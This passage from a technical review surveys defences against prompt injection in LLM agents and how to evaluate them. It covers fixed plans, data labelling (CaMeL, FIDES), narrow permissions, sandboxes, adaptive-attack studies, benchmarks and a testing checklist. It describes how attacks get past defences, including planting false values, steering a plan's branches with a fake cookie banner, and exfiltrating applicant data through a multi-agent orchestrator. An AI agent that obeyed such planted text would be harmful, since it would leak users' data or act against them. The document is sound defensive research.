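Input filters and second-model checks both miss some injected steps, so a defender also needs to limit what the agent can do once planted text has misled it. Ordinary software enforces most of these limits, so they can hold even when no model detects the attack. They also prevent some useful work, and how much varies greatly with the kind of task.

### Fixing the plan before reading anything

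In plan-then-execute, a trusted planner writes the tool calls using only the user's request, and software then carries them out. The lasagne assistant would plan to search, open a result, extract the ingredients and save a list. A note on the recipe page can't add a step that emails the user's address, because the planner finishes the plan before the software opens the page. PlanGuard makes a similar plan but uses it only to check the agent's choices.

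Something still has to read the page. Many designs use a quarantined model, which has no tools and whose answers the planner never reads. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a short example of such a plan:

1. Read the messages in a channel and store them.
2. Have the quarantined model find Bob's email address in the messages.
3. Send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.

Text planted in the channel can't add a fourth step to the plan, but it can make the quarantined model return the wrong address. The agent then follows its plan exactly and writes to a stranger. Agent data injection exploits this weakness, which is why plan-then-execute did little to stop it in Choi and colleagues' tests.

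### Labelling data by its source

Information-flow control addresses false values by tracking where data came from. In May 2025, a Microsoft team applied this old security technique to agents in a system called FIDES. As Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe it, the software labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted. If users A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D another, only the users on both lists may read a text that combines them:

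$$\{A, B, C\} \cap \{B, C, D\} = \{B, C\}$$

Before a tool call runs, the software checks the labels against rules. One rule allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if the decision to make it and all its details come from trusted data. Another permits sending a message only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents. A developer can loosen a rule for particular details, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but accepting text from a web page.

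Applied naively, this rule would stop most agents from working, because one web page in the context makes every later decision untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables that the planner can pass to tools without reading them. If the planner needs to know whether an email asks for a meeting, it can ask a quarantined model for a yes or no. An attacker might change that answer but can't fit an instruction into it.

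Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, alongside a basic agent that reads everything:

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no rules | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, rules enforced | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no rules | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, rules enforced | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

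In runs without attacks, the average completion rate across the four environments fell from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES with rules. Some of that loss came from GPT-4o mishandling the variables. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

The zero counts of successful attacks depend on a manual review. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded 3 successful attacks on FIDES with rules, but Costa and colleagues discounted them because they found that in such cases the software had blocked the action, the rules permitted it, or the attack had changed only some text. Zero therefore means that no attack broke the chosen rules, and a developer who chooses poor rules is less protected even with zero breaches.

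### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines a fixed plan with labelled data. The planner writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the source and permitted readers of every value, and checks each tool call against the rules. In the example above, the interpreter would label Bob's address as coming from a channel where outsiders can post, and could refuse to send the message.

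CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. Nikolaou and colleagues write the rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. Their rule for payments is

$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{send money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient tainted} \lor \text{amount tainted}))$$

where $\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every possible path" and "tainted" means that the value depends on untrusted data. A rule can also require a step, such as getting a security team's approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. If the plan lacks that step, the planner receives the path that breaks the rule and tries again. CaMeL's own checks would catch the missing approval only when the plan reached the disconnection, after the earlier steps had already used time and tokens. CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it will sometimes reject a safe plan.

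CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*). It used nearly three times as many tokens. None of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded, but its developers showed that information could still leak indirectly, for example through errors that an attacker triggers.

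The protection can fail when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each running CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and an orchestrator gave both their tasks. An instruction planted in the database reached the messaging agent inside the orchestrator's request. The messaging agent's planner treated that request as coming from its user, so it planned an extra email that sent the applicants' details to an outsider.

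Their remedy passes outside data, with its labels attached, through a separate channel that the receiving planner can't read. They tested it on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo with five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channel. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for nearly all the successes. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so the test can't show how much CaMeL would help a model like that against stronger attacks.

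### What the proofs cover

No benchmark can show that every future attack will fail. In November 2026, Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, published definitions and theorems for plan-then-execute agents, all checked by the proof assistant Isabelle. The central definition compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and the same restrictions but never obeys planted text. Call it a leak when an attacker can tell two possible values of the user's secrets apart. The real agent is relatively secure if

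$$\text{leaks}(\text{real agent}) \subseteq \text{leaks}(\text{reference agent})$$

Suppose a user wants an assistant to send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker could then get the calendar by requesting a meeting, so an injection causes an additional leak only if it obtains something else, such as a password reset code.

Dongol's main theorem concerns a "fence", which withdraws tools from the agent. The agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if the fence permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call, starting when the agent first reads untrusted text. A later fence is not enough, because an injected call can run before the fence takes effect. The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single call, that the moment when the model obeys doesn't depend on the secrets or on earlier refusals, and that the attacker can't observe timing.

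Dongol also proved results for 25 small example agents. In the worst case, an agent that marked outside text as data could still leak, because nothing forces the model to respect the marks. CaMeL-style labels stopped a private value from being sent out directly. But when a plan chose between two harmless messages based on the quarantined model's answer, the choice could reveal something about the private data. This example covers CaMeL's normal mode, and a stricter mode is designed to close the gap.

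These proofs are about leaks, so they don't cover an injection that deletes files without revealing anything. They also leave out multi-agent systems and agents that choose each call as they go, as Codex does. An agent that refuses every call is relatively secure by this definition, so a developer has to measure useful work separately.

### Narrow permissions

Permissions can protect agents that have no fixed plan. The lasagne assistant needs to read web pages and write one file, but it doesn't need the user's email password. Progent, a 2025 system, limits permissions for each task. A language model writes rules about which tools the agent may call and what details each call may contain, and ordinary software enforces them. The model can update the rules during the task based on tool results, so text planted in those results could influence the rules.

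In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested whether an attacker could exploit this. They ran Progent on three AgentDojo environments, with the small open model Qwen2.5-7B as both the agent and the rule writer. Their adaptive attack presented the harmful action as a necessary part of the task, so that the rule writer would permit it. The figures are averages over three runs:

| Measure | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
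|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office tasks | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but that attack did worse overall than the standard one, which suggests it was weak. Narisetty and colleagues think its gentler wording made the agent itself less likely to obey. They tried one handwritten attack on one small model, and did not test attacks that reach their goal using only permitted calls. Their company, LaunchSafe, builds its security tools on this kind of defence. The drawbacks are clearer than the benefit: the agent completed 40% fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

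### When the steps are not known in advance

A fixed plan works only if the planner can foresee the steps. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, argue that AgentDojo hides this problem, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. An instruction to pay the bill in a named file, for example, needs two predictable calls. All 60 AgentDyn tasks require replanning, such as when a checkout page asks the user to log in first. With GPT-4o as the agent, the results were:

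| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Tool Filter, which selects the tools at the start | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |

CaMeL completed no tasks on any of the four models in the main comparison. DRIFT did best of the four defences because it starts with a plan but can approve departures from it. *DRIFT* (2025) presents this as evidence for rules that change during a task, though even DRIFT lost almost half the useful work. Some researchers worked on both AgentDyn and DRIFT. AgentDyn includes only tasks that need replanning, so CaMeL's zero applies to those tasks and not to an ordinary mixture.

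*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) argues that many tasks are more predictable than they look. A cookie banner may or may not appear while an agent is using a desktop computer, but the planner can write instructions for both cases in advance. A quarantined model then looks at the screen and reports which case applies. These plans averaged 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks.

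With this method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 57% of the 109 tasks that it had completed without isolation, counting a task as complete if any of five plans worked. With one plan per task, it completed 28%. These results show that fixed plans can work on a changing screen, but the agent completes far fewer tasks.

Attackers can also exploit the branches in a plan. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie banner in an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's website. The plan already contained a step for dealing with cookie banners, so the attack did not need to add one. Extra checks by other models did not reliably stop this "branch steering". Rules on tool calls also help little, because a click has no clear meaning without information about what is under the pointer.

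CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for several agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The separate data channel lowered completion for those two by less than one further point. Developers can avoid some of this loss by documenting the format of each tool's output, since the planner has to write code for results it never reads.

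### Sandboxes and confirmation

A sandbox, such as the one Codex works in, suits tasks whose plans often change, because it doesn't fix the order of the agent's actions. If the lasagne assistant could reach only recipe sites and one folder, a false step could spoil the shopping list but couldn't access the user's email.

Changes made inside a sandbox can also do harm if they leave it. In one of Dongol's examples, an injected program made no forbidden call but overwrote a value that the plan later sent to the attacker. Discarding the program's changes prevented this. A sandbox can't help with an action meant to affect the outside world, such as a payment.

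A person is the last safeguard for actions like that. CaMeL asks the user to approve some sensitive actions that depend on untrusted data. These requests have to be rare to be useful, since people tend to approve frequent ones out of habit.

The wording of the approval request also matters. In another of Dongol's examples, a user approved sending a reply, but an injected call used that approval first and sent private data to the attacker. The user's reply was never sent. When the user instead approved the exact recipient and text, only that reply could be sent. An attacker who could observe timing might still learn whether the private data matched the reply.

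### Choosing between them

Costa and colleagues offer a useful test for whether a fixed plan will work. Let $S(d)$ be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the agent's data is $d$. The task is data-independent if some sequence works for all possible data $D$:

$$\bigcap_{d \in D} S(d) \neq \varnothing$$

They classify 77 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as data-independent, although 51 of those need a quarantined model to read something. The other 20 depend on what the agent finds. Li and colleagues count only 6 that need replanning, probably because a plan with branches can handle many of the others.

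| Kind of task | Suitable design | Example | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request determines the steps | Fixed plan with labelled data | Summarise three emails and send the summary to a named colleague | A false or empty summary |
| The steps depend on a question the planner can foresee | Fixed plan with branches and restricted answers | Add a meeting to the calendar if an email asks for one | The attacker influences which branch runs |
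| The steps emerge during the work | Second-model check, narrow permissions and a sandbox | Find and fix a fault in a program | The checker misses a harmful action that the permissions allow |
| The action is irreversible and outside text supplies its details | A person approves the exact action | Pay an invoice that arrived by email | The person approves a false account number |

The last row depends on the consequences of the action, so it can apply to part of a task that otherwise suits a fixed plan. For example, the lasagne assistant could write its shopping list without asking, but should wait for the user's approval before it orders the food.

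## Testing the defences together

A defender who combines a filter, a second-model check and narrow permissions needs to know how often an attack gets past all three, and how much work the agent still completes. Most published results cover one defence at a time, and many use attacks written before the defence existed.

### What a test must state

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without these details:

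- What the attacker can write to, and what they know. An attacker may or may not know which defences the agent has.
- How many tries the attacker gets, and what they learn from each one.
- Which tasks and models the testers used. A defence can look good because the model already resists the attacks, or because the tasks never need the actions it blocks.
- What counts as success, and who or what decides.
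- How much ordinary work the agent completes with and without the defence.

"Adaptive" can describe attackers who know how the defence works or attackers who keep revising an attack after seeing what happened. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. A test can include one kind of attacker without the other.

Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) state most of these details in *Learning to Inject*. Their automated attacker could query the agent up to 260 times for each pairing of a user's task with an attacker's goal. It received feedback on whether the attack had worked and whether the agent had finished the user's task. They ran all 949 AgentDojo cases on three of the four models in the main test, and they tested whether the differences could be due to chance. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of six fixed attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time and adapted attacks succeeded 58% of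 the time. On GPT-5-nano, the rates were 1.6% and 11.5%.

### Why fixed attack sets mislead

Tuning a defence until it stops every attack in a public set shows little about how it will handle new attacks. A low attack success rate may also have nothing to do with the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that AgentDojo's standard fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a useless filter could have achieved a perfect result on that test. Adapted attacks succeeded 75% of the time.

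A defence that survives adaptive attacks may still be weak if the testers didn't try hard to break it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues studied an older problem, inputs altered so that a classifier mislabels them. They broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks.

### Twelve defences under adapted attacks

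In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, most of which had near-zero attack success in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the twelve were built to stop jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker, and the rest to stop prompt injection.

One of the prompting defences marks outside text, and another repeats the user's request after it. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The 1% came from a model already trained against injections, which let through only 5% of fixed attacks without the extra prompt. A third prompting defence, aimed at jailbreaks, failed 96 to 98% of the time.

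Training against known attacks did no better. AgentDojo's fixed attacks reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside data, but adapted attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Adapted attacks also succeeded against the other two trained defences in every case tested.

Filters held up slightly better. Attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against PIGuard. The attacker could see each filter's score, which real attackers usually can't. The last two defences rely on a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Attacks against one of these, MELON, succeeded 76% of the time on one model when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

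Those headline figures mostly come from the more vulnerable models. Nasr and colleagues also give results by model for 80 AgentDojo cases, with up to 800 tries each:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adapted attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adapted attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Marking outside text | 75.3% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
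| Repeating the request | 73.2% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Prompt Guard | 72.2% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 58.8% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| Protect AI | 39.2% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39.2% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness. The results on Gemini 2.5 Pro fit that conclusion, but on GPT-5 Mini the attack success rate fell from 75% to 47% when outside text was marked. Results varied a lot between runs of the automated attacker, so the fall may be partly due to chance. PIGuard's protection on Gemini 2.5 Pro cut the agent's useful work nearly in half and slowed attackers only modestly. Among attacks that eventually succeeded, the median number of tries rose from 13 to 46.

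People found more weaknesses than the automated attacker did. In a competition with more than 500 participants, at least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios also attempted by the automated attacker, which succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the people because there were many of them and only one automated run, but the best participant who tried all 29 scenarios still reached 75%.

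The study shows that determined attackers can break these defences, but not how often they will in practice. It also excluded plan-then-execute designs such as CaMeL, because an attack that needs an unplanned action can't succeed in most of the chosen scenarios. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a defence outside the model, but with only one adapted attack.

### AutoDojo: a weaker attacker and more defences

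Most attackers can't see a filter's scores or make 800 tries. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests defences against a more ordinary attacker. This attacker can write to some of the material the agent reads, but doesn't know which defence is in place and learns only how often an attack works. The attacker gets six rounds of revision for each goal, and the same planted text has to work across several user requests.

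The benchmark uses tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Ma and colleagues ran ten defences on five models. On GPT-4o-mini, over 389 AgentDojo cases, the results were:

| Defence | Type | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack | AutoDojo attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder to ignore instructions | Prompting | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Marking outside text | Prompting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
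| Prompt Guard | Filter | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | Limits on actions | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | Limits on actions | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ROPE | Limits on actions | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | Limits on actions | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The filters that had looked strongest weakened the most, while the attack success rate stayed below 8% for the defences that limit actions. A lower rate on AutoDojo than with the fixed attack doesn't mean a defence has become safer, because the benchmark requires a newly written attack every time, whereas a real attacker could reuse the old one. The higher of the two rates is therefore the better guide to the risk.

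On this old model, CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent did less than half as much useful work as it did without CaMeL. On GPT-5.4-mini, the agent completed 52.6% of tasks with CaMeL and 77.2% without it, and 1.8% of attacks got through CaMeL. ROPE, which blocks sensitive details that come from untrusted content, has the best balance of security and usefulness in the table, but some of the researchers who ran the comparison also developed ROPE.

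Attacks succeeded more often when the user's request was vague. With PIGuard defending GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the request specified everything and 54.2% when it left the choice of action to outside content, such as a to-do list on a web page. The 54.2% figure comes from only 24 cases across four user tasks. The same pattern appeared in two of AgentDyn's three groups of tasks but not in the third.

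Giving the attacker twelve rounds instead of six slightly raised its success rate against PIGuard, from 28.0% to 30.8%. Telling it the filter's scores and the reasons for failure lowered the success rate to 23.4%, apparently because the attacker concentrated on passing the filter and wrote text that the agent then ignored. A better-informed attacker doesn't always make a test harder, so defenders should test against more than one kind of attacker.

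Ma and colleagues ran each full evaluation once and give no margins of error. Most of their target models are also small. With no defence, Claude Haiku 4.5 let through only 1.8% of AutoDojo attacks, which left little for any defence to improve.

### PIPETTE: training on varied attacks

Developers often collect successful attacks and train the agent to resist them. In November 2026, He and colleagues found that training on attacks from the most successful automated attacker can produce a weaker defence than training on a less successful attacker's. On the small model Qwen3-4B, one attacker succeeded on 68.75% of training tasks and another on 33.39%. After one type of training, new attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time against the agent trained on the first attacker's output and 27.5% against the agent trained on the second's. Training on the more successful attacker's output produced the less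 robust agent in three of four such comparisons.

They attribute this to the attackers repeating a few ideas in different words. PIPETTE therefore gives its automated attacker a larger reward for successful attacks of a different kind from those already collected. It then trains the agent to check whether a tool result contains text meant to redirect it, and whether each planned call serves the user's request. Further feedback on individual words discourages the agent from giving up whenever something looks suspicious.

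He and colleagues trained on AgentDyn tasks and tested on 40 pairings of user task and attacker's goal from AgentDojo. Two automated attackers had about 250 tries at each:

| Model | Defence | First attacker succeeds | Second attacker succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MetaSecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 29.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% | 41.2% |
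| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% | 92.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Developer's own training | 50.0% | 92.5% | 50.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% | 49.5% |

The fall on gpt-oss-20b, from 37 successes to 4, is far too large to be chance, and the agents still did nearly as much useful work. It is less clear that variety caused the fall, because PIPETTE's attacker also collected the most training examples, and the language model that judged their variety wasn't checked against human ratings.

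The low rates may also be partly due to a weak attacker. The attacks came from a model with 4 billion parameters that had no instructions specific to PIPETTE. In the same test, MetaSecAlign let through at most 12.5% of attacks, whereas Nasr and colleagues reached 96% against a larger MetaSecAlign model, and Chen and colleagues reached 21.9%. Until someone attacks PIPETTE with similar effort, its attack success rate of 0 to 10% is best read as an improvement over the alternatives in one test.

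### What zero successes can prove

Suppose a test makes 720 attempts and none succeeds, as in the Trajectory Labs test of Claude Code. If the true success rate is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

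With 720 attempts the limit is about 0.4%, or 1 success in 240.

But if the 720 attempts are 72 scenarios repeated ten times, they are probably not independent, because an attack that fails once is likely to fail again for the same reason. In the extreme case, where all ten repeats always give the same result, the test contains only 72 separate pieces of evidence, and the limit across scenarios is about 4%. PIPETTE's zero on Llama 3.1 8B comes from 40 pairings, so its limit is about 7%.

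These limits apply only to attacks like those tested. Neither 720 nor 7,200 attempts would give an upper limit for a kind of attack the testers didn't think of.

### Why miss rates don't simply multiply

Suppose a filter misses 20% of attacks and a second-model check misses 17%. Multiplying the two gives 3.4%, which is correct only if the errors are independent. The general formula is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{filter misses}) \times P(\text{check misses} \mid \text{filter misses})$$

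The last term is the check's miss rate on the attacks that the filter missed. Out of 1,000 attacks, 200 pass the filter. If the check misses 17% of those, 34 get through. If it misses half of them, 100 get through, or 10% of all attacks. The check's overall miss rate can still be 17% in the second case if it does much better on the 800 attacks that the filter would have stopped.

The two defences' errors probably overlap. Choi and colleagues' false-data attacks passed Prompt Guard every time, and a second model that compared actions with the user's request stopped few of them. An attacker who adapts to the whole system will also keep whatever gets past both defences. The only way to find the combined miss rate is to run the defences together and count the attacks that both miss.

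False alarms should also be measured with all the defences switched on. A harmless task may fail because the filter removes something or because the check refuses an action, so the test should count how many harmless tasks the agent completes.

### Scoring whole runs

A defender can't tell how often an attack will succeed from a check's miss rate on single actions alone. Suppose the check misses 17% of harmful actions and its errors are independent. An attack that needs to get three harmful actions past the check succeeds about 0.5% of the time, while an attack that needs only one of three attempts to get through succeeds about 43% of the time.

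Some attacks have no single harmful action to score. For example, an agent may gradually drift towards one brand or skip a step, which someone can detect only by comparing the whole run with the user's request.

He and colleagues score completed runs on two questions. Let $U$ be 1 if the agent finishes the user's task and $A$ be 1 if it carries out the attacker's. In training, the agent gets credit for

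$$U \times (1 - A)$$

An agent that stops halfway scores zero, and so does one that completes both the user's task and the attacker's. Averaging the two tasks separately can hide the second kind of failure. Against the stronger attacker, the SecOPD agent finished the user's task in 37 of 40 runs (92.5%) and the attacker's in 12 (30%), so it did both in at least 9. A completed user task is therefore poor evidence that nothing went wrong. In Chen and colleagues' test, GPT-5-nano even completed more user tasks under attack than without one, because the attacker was also trying to get them completed.

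People need to check automatic scoring. Nasr and colleagues found that automated attackers could get high scores without achieving the real goal. The scoring in their competition also failed sometimes, so human judges reviewed appeals.

### What to log

To work out where an attack got through, a defender needs records from the software that runs the agent. The agent's own account won't do, since an injected step may have convinced it that a check took place. For each run, the software should record:

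- every piece of text that entered the context, with its source and the time
- the filter's score and response for each item, including the ones it let through
- each version of the plan and each change to memory, with the text the agent had read just before
- each proposed action, what the checker read, its verdict, and any later approval by a person
- the actions that ran, their results and the final state of the files or accounts involved
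- the versions of the model, instructions, tools and defences

Scores for items that passed the filter are easy to leave out of the logs, but without them nobody can tell how close the filter came to catching an attack it missed. The logs will contain private data and planted text, so they need restricted access and protection against editing.

### A checklist

1. List everyone who can write to the agent's context, plan and memory.
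2. Decide which outcomes count as harm, and how to score a whole run, before testing begins.
3. Measure how many ordinary tasks the agent completes with the defences off and then on.
4. Run a fixed set of attacks to find obvious failures, and repeat it with the defences off to see how much the model resists by itself.
5. Attack the complete system with adaptive attacks, using both automated tools and people who know the defences. Record the number of tries.
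6. Count the attacks that both the filter and the check miss, and trace each one through the logs.
7. Review a sample of the scores by hand.
8. Report the number of separate scenarios and an upper limit alongside any zero.
9. Test again whenever the model, tools, permissions or defences change.
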